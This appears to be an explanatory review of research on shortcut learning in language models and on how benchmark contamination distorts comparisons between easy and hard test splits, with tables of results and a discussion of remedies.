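In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to judge whether solutions to maths problems were right. Each solution ended with an opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the biased training data, 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones ended with this opinion. The rest ended with the opinion that the solution was correct or that the writer was unsure.

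The test had 2,600 solutions, half of them right, in three arrangements:

- **Matched:** 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones carry the "incorrect" opinion, as in training.
- **Balanced:** half of the wrong solutions and half of the right ones carry it.
- **Reversed:** 5% of the wrong solutions and 95% of the right ones carry it.

The researchers ran the same experiment on 582 short biographies, where the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals. In the biased training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. To change the genders in the biographies, they had a language model rewrite names and pronouns. The table gives the average AUC of the six models, where guessing scores 0.5.

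| Task | Training | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | No fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Maths | Biased | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Maths | Balanced | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Biographies | No fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Biographies | Biased | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Biographies | Balanced | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

The solutions are the same in all three arrangements and only the opinions move, so harder maths cannot explain the fall from 0.961 to 0.062. Moving the opinions creates odd combinations, such as a right solution followed by a claim that it is wrong. Models trained on balanced data scored almost the same in every arrangement, so these combinations in themselves add little difficulty for a model that doesn't rely on the opinion.

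In maths, the models followed the opinions almost as closely before any fine-tuning as they did after biased training, so the biased training did not create that shortcut. The maths results do show that balanced training can remove it. Biased training can also create a shortcut, as it did on the biographies, where the original models lost only 0.052 between the matched and reversed arrangements and the models with biased training lost 0.717.

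The researchers also tested the biased maths models with the "unsure" opinion on every solution. The models then scored 0.700, about the same as those with balanced training. The biased models had learned to judge the solutions equally well, but a misleading opinion influenced their answers more than their own judgement did.

That result and the fine-tuned scores in the table come from models trained to predict the whole text. When the researchers trained the models to predict only the final answer, the biased ones scored 0.673 with the "unsure" opinion, while those with balanced training scored about 0.79. In that case, the shortcut also seems to have left the models with less of the skill.

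### Sentence patterns tied to a subject area

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the link between a subject area and a grammatical template, meaning a sequence of parts of speech. This pattern is less obvious than an opinion at the end of a solution.

Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 sentences that stated facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own template, such as "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]" for facts about countries. The wording is deliberately vague so that its meaning doesn't reveal the subject area. The models then had to complete the same facts in several kinds of sentence.

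| Test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual template, original words | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Usual template, words with opposite meanings | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Usual template, random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Template from another subject area | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Unfamiliar wording might explain the drop in the last row, but harder facts cannot. The paraphrases are also unfamiliar, and the smallest model scored only 11 points higher on them than on templates from another subject area. The largest model scored 44 points higher, which is better evidence that it had tied templates to subject areas. But accuracy was very low when random words filled the usual template, so grammar alone was not enough to trigger the right answer. A clearer test would be to train a second model on the same facts with the templates shuffled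 across subject areas.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the pattern in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers for training language models. One task was to classify the sentiment of tweets. For each item, they tried every instruction template in its original wording. If the model answered correctly, they labeled the template "in-domain" for that item. Otherwise, they labeled it "cross-domain". They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms and tested the models again. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with in-domain templates and 48% with cross-domain ones, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

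This test is much weaker than the controlled one because the researchers sorted the templates by how well the model did on them. Any model that tends to give the same answer when a few words change would show a gap, regardless of what it had learned about templates and subject areas. Of the models tested, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these tasks. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative.

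### Which country is larger?

The language experiments so far changed only the fine-tuning data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed how often names appear in pretraining, then asked models to compare countries, people and other entities.

One question is whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 212 million times in the pretraining corpus of the OLMo-2 models and Brazil 67 million times, although Brazil's area is about 15 times as large. Across 215 countries and territories, mentions and area correlate at 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so "the country with more mentions is larger" is a usable rule, though it gives the wrong answer for this pair. If the two logarithms followed a joint normal distribution, the rule would be right for about 71% of pairs.

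The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens of this corpus, going through the data twice. Models this small did not learn the comparison from ordinary text, so the researchers added sentences that stated the right answer for pairs of countries. To find out what a model was relying on at each stage of training, they fitted a formula to its choices. For a question that names country A first and country B second, it is

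P(model picks A) = σ(b + w₁ log(mentions of A / mentions of B) + w₂ log(area of A / area of B)),

where σ turns any number into a probability. The constant b captures a preference for the first or last name, because the test includes every pair in both orders. The researchers then removed one term at a time and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices. When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the training text, three strategies appeared in turn:

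1. **Frequency:** the model picks the country it has seen more often. This peaked at about step 200 of 7,560 and had faded by step 1,000.
2. **Position:** the model picks whichever country comes first, or whichever comes last.
3. **Area:** the model picks the larger country. This emerged at about step 2,500 and grew steadily.

Models trained with 0.01% comparison sentences or none never got past the position stage. Models trained with 1% went straight from frequency to area. Area became about as important on pairs that the researchers had left out of the comparison sentences as on pairs they had included, so the models had not simply memorised the pairs.

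The researchers selected passages of ordinary text so that every country had roughly the same number of mentions. They also made a version of the comparison sentences that used all countries about equally often. The most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest when both datasets had natural frequencies, and 11 times as often when both were evened out. Evening out the ordinary text greatly weakened the frequency stage, and evening out both nearly eliminated it. The models also learned to compare areas earliest and most reliably when both were even.

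The frequency stage is weaker partly because the formula uses counts from the altered text, which can explain very little when they are nearly equal. The earlier learning of the right answer is more informative because the formula doesn't guarantee it. However, evening out the mentions also changes the topics. It can remove passages about American politics and add passages about fruit in Madagascar, and the researchers acknowledge that such differences could affect the results.

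The frequency rule never disappeared completely. At the end of training, models trained on natural frequencies were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. This is better evidence of a preference for familiar names than a drop on PopQA, because every pair contains a more common name and a rarer one, so a model that knew little about the rarer country would be at a disadvantage whichever answer was right. But common countries tend to be larger, so pairs in which the rarer country is larger may also be closer in area and therefore harder.

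Chan and colleagues examined versions of the OLMo-2 models saved at different points in their training on ordinary text. The 1B and 7B models never learned to compare areas. The 13B model learned to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. The models were tested on nine comparisons, each asked in both directions, for 18 tests in total. In the earliest saved version of the 32B model, name frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of them. Those 15 include eight of the nine tests that asked for the smaller or earlier item. Picking the more common name is usually wrong on these tests, so early knowledge of the right answers probably does not explain the result.

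Results from the later training stages varied by task. After this training, the 32B model picked the right country in both orders of presentation for 78% of pairs. When asked which of two universities had more students, it still picked whichever came first for 37% of pairs.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects from existing models and their training text. One question was whether a model completes a sentence with the word that most often appears alongside its subject. For the web browser Safari, that word is "Apple", which appears with it in 269 sentences, followed by "Google", with 256. The researchers compared how often models answered with the most common word and with the runner-up. They included sentences such as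 "Safari was sold to ...", where "Apple" is unlikely to be right, to detect models that ignore the rest of the sentence.

The most common companion also tends to have a higher count, so they adjusted for this with a standard formula from causal inference:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z).

Here X is whether a word is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that word, and Z is the range for how many times the word and the subject appear together, such as 101 to 1,000. "Do" means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. The effect is the difference between the results for the word that appears most often with the subject and the results for the second most frequent.

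For BERT-base, a 2018 language model, being the word that most often appeared with the sentence's subject raised a word's chance of being the answer by 18.5 points. Being the word that most often appeared with the rest of the sentence, whatever the subject, raised it by 12.4 points. Having the exact sentence in the training text raised it by only 3.0 points.

The formula behind these estimates is valid only if the researchers' diagram of which variables influence which is right. They also assume that they have measured everything that affects both the cause and the outcome, which they call a "strong and untestable assumption". The method also requires the training text, and RoBERTa's was not public, so they had to train their own version of that model.

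Part of the 18.5 points may come from facts that BERT had learned. The word that co-occurs most with another is often the right answer, as with Paris and France, and this estimate adjusts for the counts but not for whether the answer is right.

### From small experiments to large models

The frequency experiment used models about 1/200 the size of OLMo-2 32B. The larger models went through similar stages, but nobody changed their training text, so Chan and colleagues do not claim to have shown that frequency caused those stages in the larger models.

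Repeating the experiment on a large model would take far more compute. Each small run took about two hours on four H100 GPUs. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, a single run like the main training stage of OLMo-2 32B, which covered five trillion tokens, would take about half a million times as much compute as a small run, and the experiment needs several runs.

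The planted correlations are also stronger than many natural ones. The rules behind VQA-CE, for example, only have to be right 30% of the time. When Matton and colleagues lowered the share in the biased biographies from 95% to 75%, the AUC on the reversed test rose from 0.271 to 0.878. Part of that increase arose because the reversed test also used the 75% share, which made it milder. Even so, results at 95% are a poor guide to the effect of a weaker correlation.

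Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, and each of the maths and biography runs needed only one GPU. But fine-tuning starts from a model that may already have the shortcut, as the maths models did.

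## How does contamination distort the comparison?

Contamination can raise the score on the easy split, the hard split or both, so it can make the gap between them smaller or larger than it would otherwise be. The effect depends on what test data was in the training data, how well the model memorised it, and which split it belongs to.

### Leaked items, source facts and familiar combinations

Training data can spoil a split in three ways:

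- **Leaked items:** it contains the test questions themselves, often with their answers.
- **Source facts:** the questions are new to the model, but the documents behind them are not.
- **Familiar combinations:** it contains the words or objects in the very combinations that the hard split was meant to hold out.

In *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), the researchers sort contamination into five types according to the safeguard it defeats.

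| Type | What reaches the model | A safeguard that fails | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if reworded or translated | Searching for copied wording | Keeping the items private |
| Derivative | The document the item came from | Keeping the items private | Controlling the sources, or combining several in one question |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event the item asks about | Controlling the sources | Asking about events unresolved when training ended |
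| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Writing new items after training | Changing names or numbers and comparing the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Any control on the training data | Cutting off access and reviewing what the model did |

Leaked items are direct contamination, and source facts are derivative contamination. Familiar combinations do not exactly match any type in the table, but they are closest to distributional contamination, because even a private, newly written item can use a combination that the model has often seen.

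Angulo and colleagues add that earlier exposure is contamination only if it lets a model score well without the ability being tested. PopQA is meant to measure what a model has learned about an entity, so it doesn't matter if the model has read the entity's Wikipedia page, only if it has read PopQA's questions. But if the designers of a private medical reasoning test base it on published case reports, a model may recall the reports instead of reasoning.

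Differences in where items come from can also create a score gap between two parts of one benchmark. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday activity, takes some items from WikiHow, a how-to website, and others from ActivityNet, a collection of described videos. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduced a family of French and English models, reports that models with high HellaSwag scores also tended to have a large gap between the two parts. These models may have trained on the WikiHow articles, or they may have trained on more instructional text in general, which would be a legitimate way to improve at the task.

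### What a leak does to the gap

Suppose a model has memorised a share k of a split and always answers those items correctly. If its accuracy without the leak would be a, its observed accuracy is

observed = k + (1 − k)a.

Take a model with clean scores of 80% on the easy split and 50% on the hard one.

| Share leaked, easy / hard | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 80% | 50% | 30 |
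| 40% / 40% | 88% | 70% | 18 |
| 40% / none | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| None / 40% | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| None / 60% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

If a model has memorised leaked answers for the same fraction k of both splits, the accuracy gap between the easy and hard splits is multiplied by 1 − k, because memorisation corrects more errors on the hard split. An equal leak can therefore hide reliance on a shortcut. A leak in the easy split alone exaggerates the gap.

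If we know k, the fraction of items that leaked, we can solve for the clean accuracy, a = (observed − k) / (1 − k), but only if the leaked items are typical of their split. Suppose a model's clean accuracy on the hard split is 50%, and 40% of the split leaks. Its score stays at 50% if it would have answered all the leaked items correctly anyway, but rises to 90% if it would have got them all wrong.

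Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how much contamination changes test scores. They compared pairs of 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same text, except that one model's text also included between 1 and 256 copies of certain test questions. They repeatedly drew sets of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 30% of each set leaked. The error is the typical difference between the contaminated model's score and the clean model's score.

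| Leaked questions | Copies of each | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 64 or 256 | 10.3 |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 |

With 30% of the questions leaked, the score can't rise by more than 30 points. An error of 29.2 points means the clean model got nearly all the leaked hard questions wrong and the contaminated model got nearly all of them right. The same amount of leakage among easy questions made almost no difference.

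### A leaked item is not always a memorised one

The first row of that table also shows that a single copy had little effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models trained with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. Those models had at most 344 million parameters, so 100 is not a threshold for current models. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so two models trained on the same leaked data can have different values of k. The difference between their split gaps then partly reflects how much each model memorised.

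Training after a leak also affects how much the leak raises test scores. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four models, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens of additional pretraining. Near the start, they put five copies of the GSM8K test, a set of school maths problems. The leak gave the models an early advantage over clean copies, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining. It returned when the models were trained further on GSM8K's separate training questions, and was then mostly between 2 and 4 points.

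They also tested the models on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K questions. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the leak helped on GSM8K but barely helped on GSM-Plus, so it widened the gap between the two. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the leak helped on both, and in the larger models it did little to widen the gap.

These effects are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error on a difference between two models can be almost 4 points. The experiment is better evidence that a leak's effect on scores can fade and return than of how large that effect is.

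The formula also assumes that a leak affects only the leaked items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that the data used for the later training of Olmo 3, an open model, contained duplicates of test items with the same content but different wording. Fine-tuning on duplicates of some test items also raised scores on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on non-duplicate items about similar topics had no such effect. A leak can therefore raise *a* as well as *k*, and removing the leaked items from the test would not undo that.

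### Were the new combinations really new?

A hard split can lose its purpose even if no test item leaks. COGS, like CFQ and VQA-CP, depends on knowing everything the model trained on. It keeps words such as "hedgehog" out of the object role in its training set, but a model pretrained on web text has almost certainly read sentences in which someone sees a hedgehog.

In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky tested the effect of this exposure using T5, a language model pretrained on C4. They replaced the held-out words in COGS with either invented strings, such as "bahufowu", that they had checked were absent from C4, or new vocabulary entries. Each new entry had an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model) that T5 had never used in pretraining. They then fine-tuned T5 on the altered training set.

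On the full COGS test, T5 scored 83% with real words, 64% to 69% with invented strings, and 6% to 32% with new vocabulary entries. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models handle new combinations.

An invented word may be hard for the model to process even in a role where the model has already seen it. Extra sentences that kept each word in its original role tested for this. The table covers only the questions about words in new roles, not those that test new sentence structures.

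| Held-out words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New entries, random embeddings | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| New entries, two other kinds of embedding | 38–40% | 7% |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in the new role than in the familiar one. Its drop of 14 to 19 points on the full test could therefore come mostly from the strange words, not from losing its earlier exposure to the combinations. With new vocabulary entries, T5 scored 31 to 43 points lower in the new role than in the familiar one. However, a smaller T5 with no pretraining scored 75% on the full test with such entries, while the pretrained version scored 28%. Pretraining apparently made the new entries harder to use, so these low scores don't isolate the effect of exposure either.

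The 83% score comes from *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021), whose other results also suggest that exposure isn't the whole explanation. A model pretrained only to translate German into French scored 83.4% on COGS, compared with 62.7% for the same design without pretraining. It can't have gained those 21 points from seeing words like "hedgehog" in English sentences during pretraining, so pretraining must also teach something more general that helps with the task.

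### Different benchmarks, different rankings

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) repeated the word replacement on two more datasets, SCAN and GeoQuery, which pairs questions about geography with database queries. The pretrained models again did much worse with invented words, while the models trained from scratch did not. Every word is equally unfamiliar to a model before it is trained from scratch, so this is what we would expect if the pretrained models had benefited from knowing the real words. The result doesn't show whether they benefited from knowing the words in general or from having seen the held-out combinations during pretraining.

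They mainly asked whether different tests of new combinations agree about which models are best. They ranked six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The τ between pairs of splits averaged 0.22. Retraining the same models with different random starting points and testing them on the same split gave a τ of 0.76, so chance in training explains only part of the disagreement. Of the 153 pairs of splits, 10 reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement.

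The average τ was 0.38 between splits of the same dataset made by different methods, and 0.32 between splits of different datasets made by the same method. Even among tests that all held out longer sentences, it was only 0.16. A drop on one such split is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles new combinations in general. Replacing the words raised agreement among the altered GeoQuery and COGS splits only from 0.63 to 0.66, so exposure to real words was not the main reason for the disagreement.

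Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, found the same problem in tests that pair captions with images. In one of them, ARO VG-A, a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "the white dog and the brown cat" instead of "the brown dog and the white cat". The researchers checked which pairings of attribute and object occur in COCO, which they used as a stand-in for the models' later training data. The correct captions overlapped with COCO 79.8% of the time, and the swapped ones 41.8%.

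This gives models a shortcut. If those figures are shares of captions, a program could choose the caption that overlaps with COCO and guess when both or neither do. It would score 50% plus half the difference between the figures, or 69%, without looking at the image.

Only 1.2% of the items had no overlap with COCO in either caption. When Peng and colleagues kept only the items in which all or none of the pairings occurred in COCO, the ranking of the models changed. On synthetic images with known training pairings, all nine versions of CLIP became steadily less accurate from seen to unseen pairings. The results on two other benchmarks were similar but noisier.

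### Leaked test sets in current models

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues measured leaked test items in four public base models, meaning models not yet turned into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer all matched.

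On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this happened for 96.3% of the items with Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 73.8% with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. Most of the 20 benchmarks tested showed little or no leakage in most models.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. This adjusted score is a lower limit on clean accuracy, not an estimate of it. In the formula's terms, it is (1 − k)a, so a model with k = 0.8 can't score more than 20%, however capable it is.

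We can use the published figures to separate ERNIE's accuracy on the leaked items from its accuracy on the rest.

| Benchmark | Leaked | Reported score | Leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |
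| ARC Challenge | 2.7% | 98.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 98% |

On GSM8K, the model got about 86% of the questions not flagged as leaked right, but its adjusted score of 17.2% suggests it can barely do school maths. On GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got about a quarter of the leaked items wrong, though it could write them out with their answers. The assumption that a model always answers leaked items correctly can therefore be badly wrong. Accuracy on the other items is also an unreliable measure of clean accuracy, because the leaked items may be easier or harder, and some of the others may have leaked without the model writing them out.

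In ARC, 2.7% of the Challenge Set was leaked, compared with under 0.1% of the Easy Set. ERNIE's reported gap between the two sets was 1.1 points. Marking leaked items wrong raises the gap to 3.8, but excluding them leaves it at about 1.1, so most of the apparent increase comes from the method of adjustment. Both scores are also so close to 100% that the gap is of little use as a measure.

Checking whether a model can reproduce test items can also give a misleading picture of contamination. On WinoGrande, each of the four models wrote out 12.6% to 14.4% of the items. But WinoGrande problems come in near-identical pairs, so a model that has just seen one problem can produce its twin without having trained on it. A model that writes out no test items may still have trained on them.

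### Detecting which split leaked

To correct a split gap, we need a separate value of k for each split. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three statistical methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given dataset. In the main comparison, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

One test used three sizes of OLMo 2. These models had trained on GSM8K's training split, but not on its test split or on either split of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The methods had to identify which of the six splits the models had seen.

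- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares how predictable two sets of text are for the model, one suspected and one known to be unseen. It correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions, but it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP. It was right in 12 of 18 cases.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** replaces the unseen set with text from a generator. It was right in 13 of 18 cases, mostly because it nearly always answered "not trained on". It missed the GSM8K training questions in two of three models, and the GSM8K test set was too small for it to run.
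- **CoDeC** checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset makes it less confident, a possible sign of memorisation. It was right in 9 of 18 cases and gave similar scores to seen and unseen parts of the same benchmark.

The errors of LLM Dataset Inference are the most relevant here. The method needs an unseen set that closely resembles the suspected one, and Zarzecki and colleagues think it may have detected differences in style or difficulty between the training and test questions. In an earlier test with models trained on the Pile, where the two sets closely matched, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. Easy and hard splits differ by design, so if we used one as the reference for the other, the method could report the difference we want to study as a leak.

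### Which remedies restore the meaning of a gap?

The score gap between the easy and hard splits can be interpreted as intended only if neither score depends on memorised items and the hard items are still rare or new for the model being tested. Most remedies address only part of these requirements.

| Remedy | Leaked items | Source facts | Familiar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Prevents them while the items stay private | No effect | No effect |
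| Fresh items | Prevents them until the items spread | Helps only with events after training | No effect |
| Novel words | Makes recalled answers less useful | Helps if the whole subject is invented | Prevents them for those words |
| Open training data | Lets researchers look for them | Lets researchers look for them | Lets researchers count them |

Private or fresh items can stop memorisation from distorting the scores if the designer replaces both splits. If only the hard split is new, leaked easy items will still widen the gap. Neither remedy makes the combinations being tested new to the model. For example, a private question about a hedgehog still uses a word that the model has seen in every grammatical role.

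A lower score on fresh items than on old ones can be hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the changed ones may also be harder. Testing a model that had seen neither version would help separate these explanations.

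Novel words restore the conditions that a test such as COGS assumes, but they also add a difficulty that the original test didn't have. The designer should therefore compare the score for the new role with the score for a familiar one, as Kim, Linzen and Smolensky did, rather than with the old score. Novel words can't be used in questions about real people and places, because replacing the name removes the knowledge that the question is meant to test.

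Open training data is the only one of these remedies that lets researchers check whether a supposedly rare item was rare for a particular model, and then sort the test again using the right counts. Indexes such as infini-gram make it practical to count names and phrases, but counting how often "hedgehog" is the object of a verb requires grammatical analysis of the text. Standard searches for matching text also miss reworded copies of test items, so Spiesberger and colleagues had to compare the items by meaning with all of Olmo 3's later training data.

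Wei and colleagues also propose that developers deliberately plant some test items in the training data, with a known number of copies. The planted items show how the model behaves on text it has memorised, which helps to estimate how likely it is to have memorised other items. Ten planted items were enough to calibrate a simple detector. Combining a detector with a second model's estimate of how hard each question was reduced the error from 13.1 points to 1.8 when heavily copied questions had leaked at random.

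The correction left an error of 15.4 points when the leaked questions were all hard, and it increased the error from 0.5 to 11.2 points when they were all easy. Errors this large exceed many of the split gaps that researchers want to explain. The experiment covered only exact copies, and outsiders can't use the method unless the developer plants the items before training.

Published scores rarely come with enough information to choose between these corrections. Angulo and colleagues had two people check 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none covered all five types. The two often disagreed about how to classify what they read, so the 5% is approximate.
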